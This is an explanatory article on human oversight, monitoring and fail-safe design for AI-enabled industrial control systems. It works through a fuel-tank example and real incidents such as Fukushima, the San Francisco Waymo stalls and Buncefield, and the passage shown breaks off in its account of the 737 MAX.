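# Human oversight and fail-safe design for AI-enabled control systems

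## How physical processes are controlled and where AI enters

In an AI-enabled control system, a learned model advises on, chooses or carries out actions on a physical process, such as a cooling plant, a chemical unit, a power grid or a vehicle. These systems are part of operational technology, the computers, networks and devices that monitor and move physical equipment. Engineers and regulators usually ask for three safeguards: a person who can understand and stop the AI, monitoring that detects when something goes wrong, and a design that leaves the system in a safe condition after a failure. How well each safeguard works depends on the equipment around the AI and on how fast the process changes.

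### The control loop

Most automatic control uses a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as level or temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a set point, the target value, and calculates a correction. An actuator (such as a valve, motor or circuit breaker) applies the correction, the sensor measures the effect, and the cycle repeats. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this closed-loop control in its 2023 guide to the security of operational technology. In open-loop control, the equipment follows established settings regardless of the result. In manual mode, people control the process entirely.

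Consider an invented fuel tank with a cross-section of 20 square metres, which overflows when the fuel stands 10 metres deep. The net inflow, meaning what enters minus what leaves, can reach 0.1 cubic metres a second. Dividing the inflow by the cross-section gives the speed at which the level rises:

0.1 m³/s ÷ 20 m² = 0.005 m/s, or 5 millimetres a second.

A conventional controller would set the inflow by a formula. The usual one, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, adds three terms:

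u = K₁·e + K₂·∫e dt + K₃·de/dt

u is the command to the valve, and e is the gap between the set point and the measured level. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap accumulated so far, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. An engineer picks the three constants and can work out beforehand what the controller will do in a given situation. On this tank, however, an AI sets the inflow using a model with far more parameters. Training has adjusted those parameters, and an engineer can learn very little by reading them.

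Control loops can also be layered. A slow loop might set tomorrow's target level from the delivery schedule, while a faster one moves the valve to reach it. According to NIST, each cycle of such a loop takes from milliseconds to minutes.

### The equipment around the loop

The controller in a factory is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads its sensors, runs a stored program and commands its actuators in a repeating cycle called a scan. Supervisory systems sit above the local controllers. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems collect readings from scattered sites such as pipelines, substations and railway lines, and let a control centre send commands back. A distributed control system (DCS) does similar work within one location, such as a refinery, where a supervisory computer sends set points to many local controllers. Operators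 in the control room use screens to follow the process and change set points, and a database called a historian stores the record of the process.

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort industrial systems into levels, from physical equipment at Level 0 to office networks at Levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight partner agencies, gives examples of AI at each level.

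| Purdue level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of the data that train the models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot local anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | SCADA, DCS and operator screens for one process | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, historians | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
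| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents, often working on exported plant data |

The level determines how many checks a mistake must pass before it affects physical equipment. A poor maintenance forecast at Level 3 still has to go through a planner and a technician, whereas a poor command at Level 1 reaches the valve on the next scan.

### Four roles for AI

Machine learning fits a model to data so that it can predict or decide without explicit rules for each case. Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program tries actions, in a simulator or on the real process, and learns which earn the most reward over time. An AI agent is software that uses such models to make decisions and start actions by itself. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, uses the newer umbrella term "physical AI" for systems that perceive,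 model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. This definition covers robots as well as plant controllers.

In the mildest role, the AI advises an operator. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, a company announcement from September 2026, describes agents for chemical and energy plants. Their models learn the normal pattern across thousands of process variables and flag departures from it, which ControlRooms says happens before conventional alarms go off. The agents then help plant staff resolve the problem. On the tank, an AI in this role might report that the fuel is rising faster than the delivery plan implies. The valve stays where it is until the operator moves it, so the AI can do harm only through what the operator believes or overlooks.

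An AI can also choose set points and leave a conventional controller to hold them. Evonik, a German chemicals company, reported in November 2026 that AI was helping its Oxeno business save energy. It said that running a chemical plant involves deciding which temperatures are best, how to run a column and what to do about raw materials of varying quality. Many such decisions end up as set points. Either an operator reads the AI's suggestion and enters it into the controller, or the software writes it in directly, a difference that is easy to miss in descriptions of these products. In the tank example, the AI would choose a level of 8 metres instead of 7, and a PID controller would work the valve. Engineers can then limit the damage from a bad choice fairly easily by having the controller reject any target above a fixed height.

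That buffer disappears when the AI drives the actuators itself. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the elastomers business of JSR tested such a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, in a chemical plant for 35 days. Oil Review Middle East's *Yokogawa unveils autonomous control AI service for use with edge controllers* reports that existing control methods could not run that part of the plant, and staff had been setting its valves by hand on their own judgement. The AI took over that work. AI functions have since become standard in CENTUM, the company's plant control system, in a version on sale from 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The AI on the fuel tank also controls its process directly, setting the inflow in every cycle without anyone approving the individual commands.

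In the remaining role, the AI writes or changes the control logic rather than running the process itself. Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, built a language-model agent for a machine that sorts chrome, red and black metal discs with light sensors and a pneumatic cylinder. An engineer asks in ordinary language for a new sequence of discs, and the agent writes the PLC program. The agent's four levels of access let it advise, write code, compile the code, and deploy it to the machine. The engineer triggers the compilation and must explicitly confirm the deployment. Besides giving the agent a list of signals and labels, Kersting and Benndorf had to explain where the magazines stood and which way the belt ran. They demonstrated the agent on this one machine and left measuring its accuracy to future work.

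Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, measured the accuracy of programs written by seven language models. They gave the models 65 tasks based on descriptions of ten industrial plants, and tools to compile the code, run a test copy, force its inputs and repair what failed. On average, 89.4% of the programs compiled inside the surrounding project. Agreement between the programs' outputs and those of a reference program averaged only 52.2 out of 100, with programs that failed to build or run scored as zero. Average scores ranged from 31.3 for the weakest model to 65.4 for GPT-5.5.

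In one refinery task, the program had to output a set point of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter was faulty. The agent's draft compiled, but it produced 2,500 when the test forced a low flow. The agent used that result to correct the code. Without the test, the error would have gone unnoticed in the controller until the flow really dropped.

These tools are already in industrial use. The robot maker KUKA has built the SemaPLC system into its engineering software, and users reported an average saving of 45% of PLC development time in internal project reports. The figure does not come from a controlled comparison. Engineers still lead commissioning, the on-site testing before a plant goes into operation.

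Faulty logic is a different hazard from a faulty command because it stays in place and acts whenever its condition occurs, possibly months after approval. However, the physical process usually doesn't limit how long the review can take, since the old program can keep running while an engineer reads and tests the new one. In December 2025, CISA still described language models as typically used at the business levels of the Purdue model. An agent that deploys PLC code reaches Level 1, even if a person has to trigger the deployment.

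### Why time matters more than in most software

Mistakes in controlling a physical process can be harder to undo than mistakes in office software, where an administrator can often restore a file or restart a server. If a fuel tank overflows, the control system cannot return the spilled fuel to the tank, and the vapour may ignite and destroy it. Even restarting the system may not be possible. NIST notes that many industrial processes run continuously, that their operators must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and that the equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for ordinary computers.

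Failures can also spread from one system to another. NIST gives the example of a power company that loses the microwave link carrying its supervisory data. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit may drop off the grid, cutting power to a substation. The resulting imbalance causes further failures across the grid, and the blackout can reach refineries, pipelines and waterworks.

The process also keeps moving while people think. The time available is the interval between the first warning and the harm if nothing intervenes. For the tank at full inflow, with the fuel h metres deep when the warning comes, it is

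T = (10 − h) ÷ 0.005 seconds.

A warning at 9 metres leaves 200 seconds, but slow measurement shortens that time. In an example from NIST, a control centre collects readings from remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds. In 60 seconds the tank's level can rise 30 centimetres, so the first reading above 9 metres might be 9.3 metres, leaving only 140 seconds.

Other processes allow far less time, or far more. The table puts timings from NIST beside simple calculations for four situations.

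| Process or step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a power line, before protection must act | Tens of milliseconds | A few cycles of 50-hertz current, 20 milliseconds each |
| One cycle of a control loop | Milliseconds to minutes | NIST |
| Car at 30 metres a second, obstacle 60 metres ahead | 2 seconds | Distance divided by speed |
| Interval between readings from remote sites | 5 or 60 seconds | Example in NIST |
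| Fuel tank, from 9 metres to overflow | 200 seconds | Full inflow, 5 millimetres a second |
| 1,000 cubic metres of cooling water, warming by 5 °C | Nearly 6 hours | One megawatt of excess heat |

In its design considerations, NIST says that human oversight and control are essential in most safety-critical operations, but also that people may be too slow for some processes, which then need automatic controllers. Both points are right, for different processes in the table. Nobody can approve the opening of a circuit breaker within 50 milliseconds, whereas the operator of a large cooling system has time to telephone a colleague. The tank falls between these two cases. An operator who trusts the alarm can close a valve in 200 seconds, but one who first has to work out whether the sensor, the AI or the delivery plan is at fault may well run out of time.

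An AI in the loop can make this worse, because a controller that makes changes every second can make many of them before anyone checks on it. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It adds that an AI system may be too slow for the strict timing some processes require.

Human oversight is meant to supply context and judgement that the AI lacks, and to correct or stop the AI before harm is done. Monitoring should show when the process or the AI departs from expected behaviour, while there is still time to act. Fail-safe design has to bring the process to a safe state even when the AI has failed and neither the monitoring nor the person has detected the failure.

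## What fail-safe means, and what to do when stopping is dangerous

A safe state is a condition of the process in which a given hazard cannot cause harm. When the hazard is the fuel tank overflowing, the safe state is a closed inlet valve. In a fail-safe system, a failure brings the process to a safe state.

Engineers usually achieve this by making equipment need energy to keep operating, so that it stops when the energy is lost. On a truck, compressed air holds the brakes off against springs, which apply them if an air line bursts. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, which drop into the core and end the chain reaction if the current fails. Air pressure can likewise hold the tank's inlet valve open against a spring that shuts it if the pressure fails. Alarm circuits often carry current while all is well, so a cut wire sets off the alarm.

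A fail-safe design covers only the failures its designers thought of. For example, dirt may stop a valve's spring from closing it. Engineers therefore ask how each part could fail and what the process would then do. The safe position for a valve also depends on the hazard. A spring should shut a fuel valve but should probably open a valve that supplies cooling water.

Three related terms describe other responses to a failure.

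| Term | What happens after a failure | Engineering example | On the fuel tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | The process goes to a safe state | Springs apply a truck's brakes when air pressure drops | A spring shuts the inlet valve |
| Fail-silent | The faulty part stops sending output | A computer switches itself off when its two processors disagree | The AI sends no more commands |
| Fail-operational | The process keeps running acceptably | An aircraft flies on after one of three flight computers fails | Another controller continues the filling |
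| Graceful degradation | The process continues with reduced service | A car with an engine fault limits its speed | Filling continues at a quarter of full inflow |

If the controller only goes silent, the valve may stay open, so some other device has to respond to the silence. Graceful degradation can allow more time. At a quarter of full inflow the level rises 1.25 millimetres a second, so a warning at 9 metres leaves 800 seconds instead of 200.

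### Why a watchdog misses many AI failures

A watchdog timer is the usual device for responding when a controller goes silent. It counts down, and the controller resets it with a regular signal. If the signal stops, the count reaches zero and the watchdog cuts the power to the valve or switches to another controller. If the AI controlling the tank sends a command every second and the watchdog waits three seconds, the level can rise only 1.5 centimetres before the watchdog acts.

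The watchdog protects against a crashed program or a broken network link, but not against an AI that sends wrong commands on time. Suppose the AI orders full inflow with the fuel at 9 metres. The command is within the valve's range and arrives when expected, so the watchdog resets as usual and the tank overflows 200 seconds later. The watchdog may also fail to detect a frozen AI if a separate part of the program sends the reset signal.

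Conventional controllers can also send plausible but wrong commands. A PID controller whose level sensor has stuck at 7 metres will keep filling the tank towards a set point of 8. Engineers can predict that mistake, but a learned model might also respond badly to a correct reading, and nobody can list all such readings beforehand.

CISA says adding AI to an operational network inevitably creates new failure states. It tells owners to add these to their existing safety and incident procedures, along with ways to bypass or replace the AI. For the tank, the list might look like this.

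| Failure state | Example on the tank | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| No output | The program crashes | Watchdog timer |
| Late output | A command rests on a level reading 30 seconds old | Time stamps on readings and commands |
| Frozen output | The same command repeats while the level changes | Comparison of commands with changing inputs |
| Impossible output | The AI orders a valve opening of 140% | Range check in the controller that receives the command |
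| Plausible wrong output | The AI orders full inflow at 9 metres | Separate level switch, or a check of the command's likely effect |
| Wrong input | The level sensor sticks at 7 metres | Another sensor, or a comparison with the volume delivered |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Two supply pumps run together for the first time | Comparison with the conditions covered in testing |
| Drift, a gradual loss of accuracy | The valve wears and lets through more fuel than the model predicts | Record of predicted and measured levels |
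| Tampering | An intruder alters the model or its data | Access logs, and a comparison with the approved model |

Checks for missing, late and impossible output are easy to implement and need no knowledge of fuel tanks. Detecting a plausible but wrong command requires information about the process, preferably from a source the AI does not control, such as a flow meter. If the meter shows that 10 cubic metres have entered the tank and none has left, the level should have risen by half a metre. If the level reading hasn't changed, the level sensor or the flow meter is wrong.

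### Taking the AI out of a running process

When the AI misbehaves, it is often better to remove it and keep the process running on its fallback, which is either conventional automation or manual operation. Shutting the valve every time would keep the tank safe, but it would be an expensive response to a small fault. The procedure for switching to the fallback has to exist beforehand, because 200 seconds is not enough time to work one out.

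CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's output falls below a required standard of performance or safety. On the tank, three seconds without a signal could trigger the fallback, while a level of 9.5 metres could shut the valve. An operator needs to be able to do either by pressing a button. A trigger should stay in force until someone resets it, because otherwise an intermittent fault could switch control back and forth every few seconds.

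The valve needs an instruction while the fallback takes over. A common choice is to hold the last command that passed every check. This keeps a steady process steady, but the hold needs a time limit because, at full inflow, holding the command for 10 seconds adds 5 centimetres to the level.

The fallback then has to take control without a sudden jump in output. Suppose the AI has the valve 40% open, the set point is 8 metres and the level is steady at 7.5 metres. A PID controller with K₁ = 20 percentage points per metre would calculate 20 × 0.5 = 10% from the present gap. Its integral term, which builds up over time, would still be zero, so the valve would jump from 40% to 10%. This hardly matters on a tank, but in a long pipeline or a boiler such a jump could cause a damaging surge.

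To prevent the jump, the engineer gives the integral term a starting value I₀ that makes the new controller's output equal the old command u₀:

I₀ = u₀ − K₁·e − K₃·de/dt

With a steady level, the last term is zero, so I₀ = 40 − 10 = 30%. The PID controller starts at 40% and moves the valve gradually from there.

The same formula is dangerous when the AI's command was the problem. Suppose the valve is fully open when the tank level is 9 metres, a metre above the set point. The present gap contributes −20%, so matching the old command would take an integral term of about 120%, and the fallback would at first keep overfilling the tank. The transfer should therefore be smooth only while the process is within its normal limits, and outside them the valve should close immediately.

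If the fallback is a person, that person needs the current valve position and level on the screen, and enough recent practice to use them.

Returning control to the AI should take longer than removing it. Someone has to find the cause first, since restarting the program may only hide it. The AI can then run in shadow mode, calculating commands that the control system records but does not carry out, while an engineer compares them with the fallback's commands. Before the switch, the process should be in conditions the tests covered, the AI's next command should be close to the present valve position, and a named person should approve the return. The AI should also start with a lower maximum inflow.

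### Processes that need active support

Fail-safe design assumes that the process can reach a safe state. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, on 11 March 2011, the reactors overheated even though the automatic shutdown worked. The plant's systems were conventional, so this was not an AI failure. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, protection systems shut down the three running reactors when sensors detected the earthquake. That ended the chain reaction, but the cores kept producing decay heat, and most of the systems that removed it needed electricity to run or to control them.

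The earthquake had cut the outside power supply, and emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high came over seawalls designed for 5.5 metres. Five of the six units lost all their alternating-current (AC) power. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their direct-current (DC) battery power over the next 10 to 15 minutes.

Unit 1's isolation condenser could cool the reactor without a pump. Steam from the reactor condensed in tubes under cold water and flowed back by gravity. There was enough cold water for eight hours. A broken pipe in this system could have drained the reactor, so a leak-detection circuit could close the system's valves. The AC-powered valves were also designed to close if the circuit lost its DC control power, which was fail-safe against a leak but cut off the cooling.

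Investigators disagree on how much this contributed. Operators had stopped the condenser just before the wave arrived, following procedures to limit the cooling rate, and the IAEA dates the loss of cooling from then. The condenser did not work when they later tried to restart it, so the IAEA infers that the inner valves had closed. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also estimates that the power loss closed the isolation valves almost completely. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) found the sequence possible but hard to confirm. It concluded that the inner valves of one loop had stayed open, and could not determine the position of those in the other. The fail-safe valves probably helped to keep the cooling off, but they were not the only cause, because the operators had already stopped the condenser.

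At Unit 3, the operators gave up a working cooling system before their fallback was ready. About 35 hours after the power loss, they turned off the emergency cooling system because they feared that the turbine driving its pump would break. They planned to switch to a fire pump that worked only at low pressure, but the relief valves needed to keep the pressure down would not open. They then spent nearly 45 minutes trying and failing to restart the old system. Anyone removing an AI controller from a process that cannot stop should first make sure the fallback works.

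An aircraft in flight also has to keep going, so its critical systems are often fail-operational. If three computers do the same calculation, a voting circuit can ignore one that disagrees with the other two. If one of the remaining pair then fails, their disagreement reveals a fault but not which computer has it, so the automatic system disconnects and the pilots take over. Voting gives less protection if all three computers run the same learned model, because they can all make the same mistake when given the same inputs.

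A two-legged robot has much less time. Treat it as a stiff pole with its weight 1 metre above the ground. If it starts with a small lean θ₀, the lean after t seconds is approximately

θ = θ₀·cosh(t ÷ 0.32)

where 0.32 seconds is the square root of the height divided by the acceleration of gravity. A lean of 1 degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.3 seconds. If cutting the power also makes the joints go slack, the robot collapses sooner. An emergency stop that simply cuts power may therefore drop the robot onto the person who pressed it. A better sequence would stop the arms, keep a simple balance controller running while the robot kneels, and only then cut the power.

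### When many machines stop together

Stopping is often reasonable for a single driverless car. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) described Waymo's driverless taxis stopping at dark signals, some in the middle of intersections.

The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed.

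A small staff shortage can cause long waits. Suppose 25 requests arrive each minute and the remote workers can answer 20. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request will wait five minutes for an answer. The stopped cars also add to the traffic, which may cause more requests.

In a filing to California's transport regulator, Waymo (2026) said the sharp rise in requests came at about 5 pm, five hours after the first signals failed. It suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

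At a city hearing, officials said that people had to move more than 60 of the stalled cars manually, and a city supervisor pointed to video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind them (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The backlog also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, pointed out that some of the taxis were blocking one another, so workers might have had to free them in a particular order.

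Judging by Waymo's figures, the cars usually handled the dark signals correctly during the power cut, but the AI-enabled system as a whole failed because its response to uncertainty depended on remote workers whom a single event could overload. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests to these workers and a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power. These changes address blackouts, but other events can also stop many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports more gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

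Data centres in Virginia had caused a similar problem for the power grid on 10 July 2024. They protect their computers from dips in grid voltage by switching to batteries and generators. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the incident in its official review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. After a fault on a 230-kilovolt line, automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line. The fault and these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

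Many of the data centres were set to move to backup power after three dips within a minute and stay there until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid, out of roughly 1,500 lost in the whole event, and did not return for hours. The sudden surplus of power raised the grid's frequency and voltage, though not to dangerous levels. NERC traced the event to conventional protection and control settings, so this was not an AI failure either.

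Each data centre had reached a safe state for its own computers by passing a disturbance on to the grid. The same thing happened on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when about 3,800 megawatts of demand disconnected after a single line fault. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, losing the first 2,970 megawatts raised the voltage, which made more data centres disconnect. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) attributes the event to the data centres' likely inability to stay connected through a voltage disturbance.

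Reconnecting everything at once could cause another disturbance, so NERC recommends agreed limits on how fast large users reconnect. The same precaution would suit a company that runs one AI model at many sites. A single bad update or lost data feed could switch every site to its fallback at once, and restarting them all together could be just as disruptive.

### The cost of false trips

A trip is an automatic shutdown when a measurement crosses a limit, and a false trip is one that happens without real danger. PJM considers the Virginia data centres' settings too sensitive, because the grid's own protection had cleared the fault correctly. Wind and solar plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of similarly sensitive settings, and PJM and its stakeholders approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. Enforceable rules requiring data centres to stay connected during disturbances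 are not due until 2027.

When an AI acts every second, even a monitor with a low error rate can cause frequent false trips. The tank's AI sends 86,400 commands a day. If the monitor wrongly rejects one in 100,000 and trips each time, it will cause about six false trips a week. If a truly dangerous command occurs once in ten years, there will be more than 3,000 false trips for every real one. CISA advises owners to compare false alarms with the rate of true ones, and warns that alarm errors can cause needless downtime, distract operators and lead to further mistakes.

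Adding sensors can help, depending on how the system combines their readings. Suppose each level sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false high reading during a given period, and a 1% chance of missing a real high level. If the sensors fail independently, the approximate chances are as follows.

| Rule for tripping | False trip | Missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 2% | 0.01% |
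| Both of two sensors | 0.01% | 2% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A system that trips when either of two sensors signals a hazard is very sensitive, but it has twice as many false trips as a system with one sensor. Requiring two out of three sensors to agree reduces both missed trips and false trips, but it takes a third sensor. The benefit shrinks if one cause, such as foam on the fuel, affects all three.

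False trips can be hazardous as well as costly. Every shutdown and restart takes a plant through conditions its staff see less often, and some safeguards strain the equipment. Fukushima's isolation condenser cooled the reactor so quickly that, according to the IAEA, operators stopped it to protect the reactor vessel.

Frequent false trips also give people a reason to switch the safeguard off. An operator who has restarted the tank six times this week may bypass the monitor to finish a delivery and forget to restore it. Even a planned bypass can still be in place when an emergency begins. At Fukushima's Unit 5, staff had disabled a pressure-lowering function on most of the relief valves for a test before the earthquake. They later had to lower the pressure through a small vent, which they opened about 14 and a half hours after the power loss.

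A bypass is less risky if it shows on the control-room screen and expires automatically. Engineers can also remove much of the temptation to use one by making the first response milder. On the tank, one suspicious command could reduce the inflow to a quarter, repeated ones could switch control to the fallback, and only a high level would shut the valve. A false alarm would then usually just slow filling for a few minutes.

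## Why protection is kept separate from the AI

The fuel tank's last safeguard is a trip that shuts off the inflow when the fuel reaches 9.5 metres. It is useful only if it still works when the AI has failed. Engineers call a safeguard a protection layer if it can prevent an accident by itself, whatever the other safeguards do. The trip can be a protection layer, and so can an operator who hears an alarm and closes a valve by hand. A second alarm on the same level sensor would not add a layer, because if the sensor stuck, neither alarm would sound.

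A safety instrumented system is an automatic protection layer with its own sensor, logic and actuator. On the tank, a float switch at 9.5 metres could cut the current to a relay, which would release the air that holds a spring-closed valve open. This valve should be separate from the one the AI adjusts. At full inflow, the fuel takes 100 seconds to rise from 9.5 metres to the rim. If the valve closes in 20 seconds, the level rises at most another 10 centimetres. None of this equipment uses a learned model, so an engineer can list the ways a float, a relay and a spring might fail and test for each.

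### How reliable a trip has to be

A trip may sit idle for years, and nobody may notice it has broken until the tank overfills. Engineers therefore rate it by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
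|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers use the probability of failure on demand for safety functions needed no more than once a year, and the hourly failure rate for those that act more often or continuously. The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve, so a program cannot be "SIL 2" by itself.

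For a simple trip, the average probability of failure on demand is approximately

PFD = λ·T ÷ 2

where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody detects and T is the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the trip has failed is close to zero. Just before the next test it is about λ·T, so the average is half of that. With 0.02 failures a year and a yearly test, the result is 0.01. This is just short of SIL 2, which requires a value below 0.01. Testing every three months would lower it to 0.0025.

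The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that staff put the trip back into service afterwards. If they leave it disabled after one yearly test in 20, it is out of action for a twentieth of the time on average, which adds 0.05 and raises the total to about 0.06. Testing mistakes then add more to the total than the hardware faults the tests are meant to find.

The formula also covers only random failures, such as a worn relay. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, programming or maintenance, and it recurs under the same conditions. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, accepts that engineers generally cannot calculate the probability of systematic failures. It instead lets developers claim to have met a target if they have followed all the standard's requirements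 for avoiding and controlling these failures.

Most of a learned model's errors are systematic. If a certain pattern of readings leads the tank's AI to command full inflow, it will probably do so every time that pattern occurs. Such a mistake has no published failure rate λ, as a relay does. This is a strong reason to treat the AI as a possible cause of accidents and to base the protection on equipment with known failure rates.

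### The tank's overflow rate

Suppose the AI causes one overfill a year that someone or something has to stop, which engineers call a demand. The operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and the trip fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the expected number of overflows is

1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

or one in 1,000 years. The result depends on the AI as well as the trip. An AI that fills the tank closer to its limit to use more of the capacity might cause ten demands a year, and the overflow rate would then be 0.01. The owner therefore needs to count the demands after every change to the model.

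Now suppose the alarm and the trip share a level sensor, which accounts for half of the trip's failures. When that sensor fails, the operator gets no alarm, so nobody is likely to step in. The other half of the trip's failures still leave the operator a 90% chance of stopping the overfill. The rate becomes

1 × (0.005 × 1 + 0.005 × 0.1) = 0.0055 a year,

or about one overflow in 180 years. Sharing one part has made an overflow more than five times as likely, although the operator and the trip are each as reliable as before. Perfecting the rest of the trip would only reduce the rate to 0.005.

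It is worse still if the AI also uses that sensor, because a reading stuck at 7 metres would then both cause the overfill and hide it. The sensor fails in this way 0.01 times a year, half of the trip's 0.02. If each of these failures leads to an overflow, the total is about 0.0105 overflows a year, ten times the original figure.

When a single cause defeats several safeguards, engineers call it a common-cause failure. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on such failures to its part on hardware. Safeguards can share other things besides sensors.

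| Shared element | How it can defeat several safeguards | Possible separation on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Level sensor | A stuck reading misleads the AI and silences the alarm and trip | A float switch used only by the trip |
| Valve | Dirt jams the valve that both the AI and the trip use | A second shut-off valve |
| Computer | A crash stops the alarm and the trip together | A relay or dedicated safety controller |
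| Network access | An intruder or a faulty AI agent changes the trip's limit | Changes possible only at the device, with a key |
| Maintenance | A technician makes the same mistake on both devices | A different person checks the trip |

### Buncefield, the 737 MAX and Triton

The fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, was designed with separate safeguards, but on 11 December 2005 petrol overflowed from Tank 912 and the vapour exploded. The blast injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account of the causes, describes a gauge that displayed the petrol level and triggered alarms at three heights. An independent switch, set above the alarms, should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines.

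The gauge stuck at 3:05 am, while the tank was still filling. All three alarms depended on its reading, so none sounded, and the control-room staff relied on alarms to tell them when to act. The switch did not work either. Petrol began to spill at 5:37 am.

The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The manufacturer had not explained this to the installers, who apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and left it off. After periodic tests, the lever therefore either stayed in a position that disabled the switch or could fall into it.

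The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, but nobody recorded these failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. The site had also used Tank 912 for about three months in 2004 while knowing that its previous switch was broken. Three months without a trip gives an average probability of failure of at least 0.25 for that year, which is too high even for SIL 1.

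The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but the contractor that maintained the gauge had also installed the switch, and the same managers failed to keep track of either. A company that puts an AI in charge of a process could repeat this mistake if it buys a separate trip but leaves the upkeep to people who do not know how the trip works.

Comparing the gauge's level reading with the filling data could have revealed that the gauge was stuck. The Competent Authority says later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm when the two didn't match. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, says a similar function was already installed at Buncefield, but staff had apparently not set it up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

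Even a supervisor who noticed the problem would have had trouble stopping the flow. The screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves. To stop the pipeline filling Tank 912, a supervisor would have had to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on a neighbouring site. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in that pipeline also rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. At the higher rate, any remaining space would fill in almost two-fifths less time. Courts later convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

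On the Boeing 737 MAX, the automatic system itself created the danger. ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records that a Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A conventional flight-control function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and that sensor gave false readings.

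Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the official findings of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019) include nine contributing factors, one of which was MCAS's dependence on a single sensor. The crew were the remaining safeguard. Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, and investigators found that the crew did not understand what the aircraft was doing (AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*). HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that neither the flight manual nor their training had covered MCAS.

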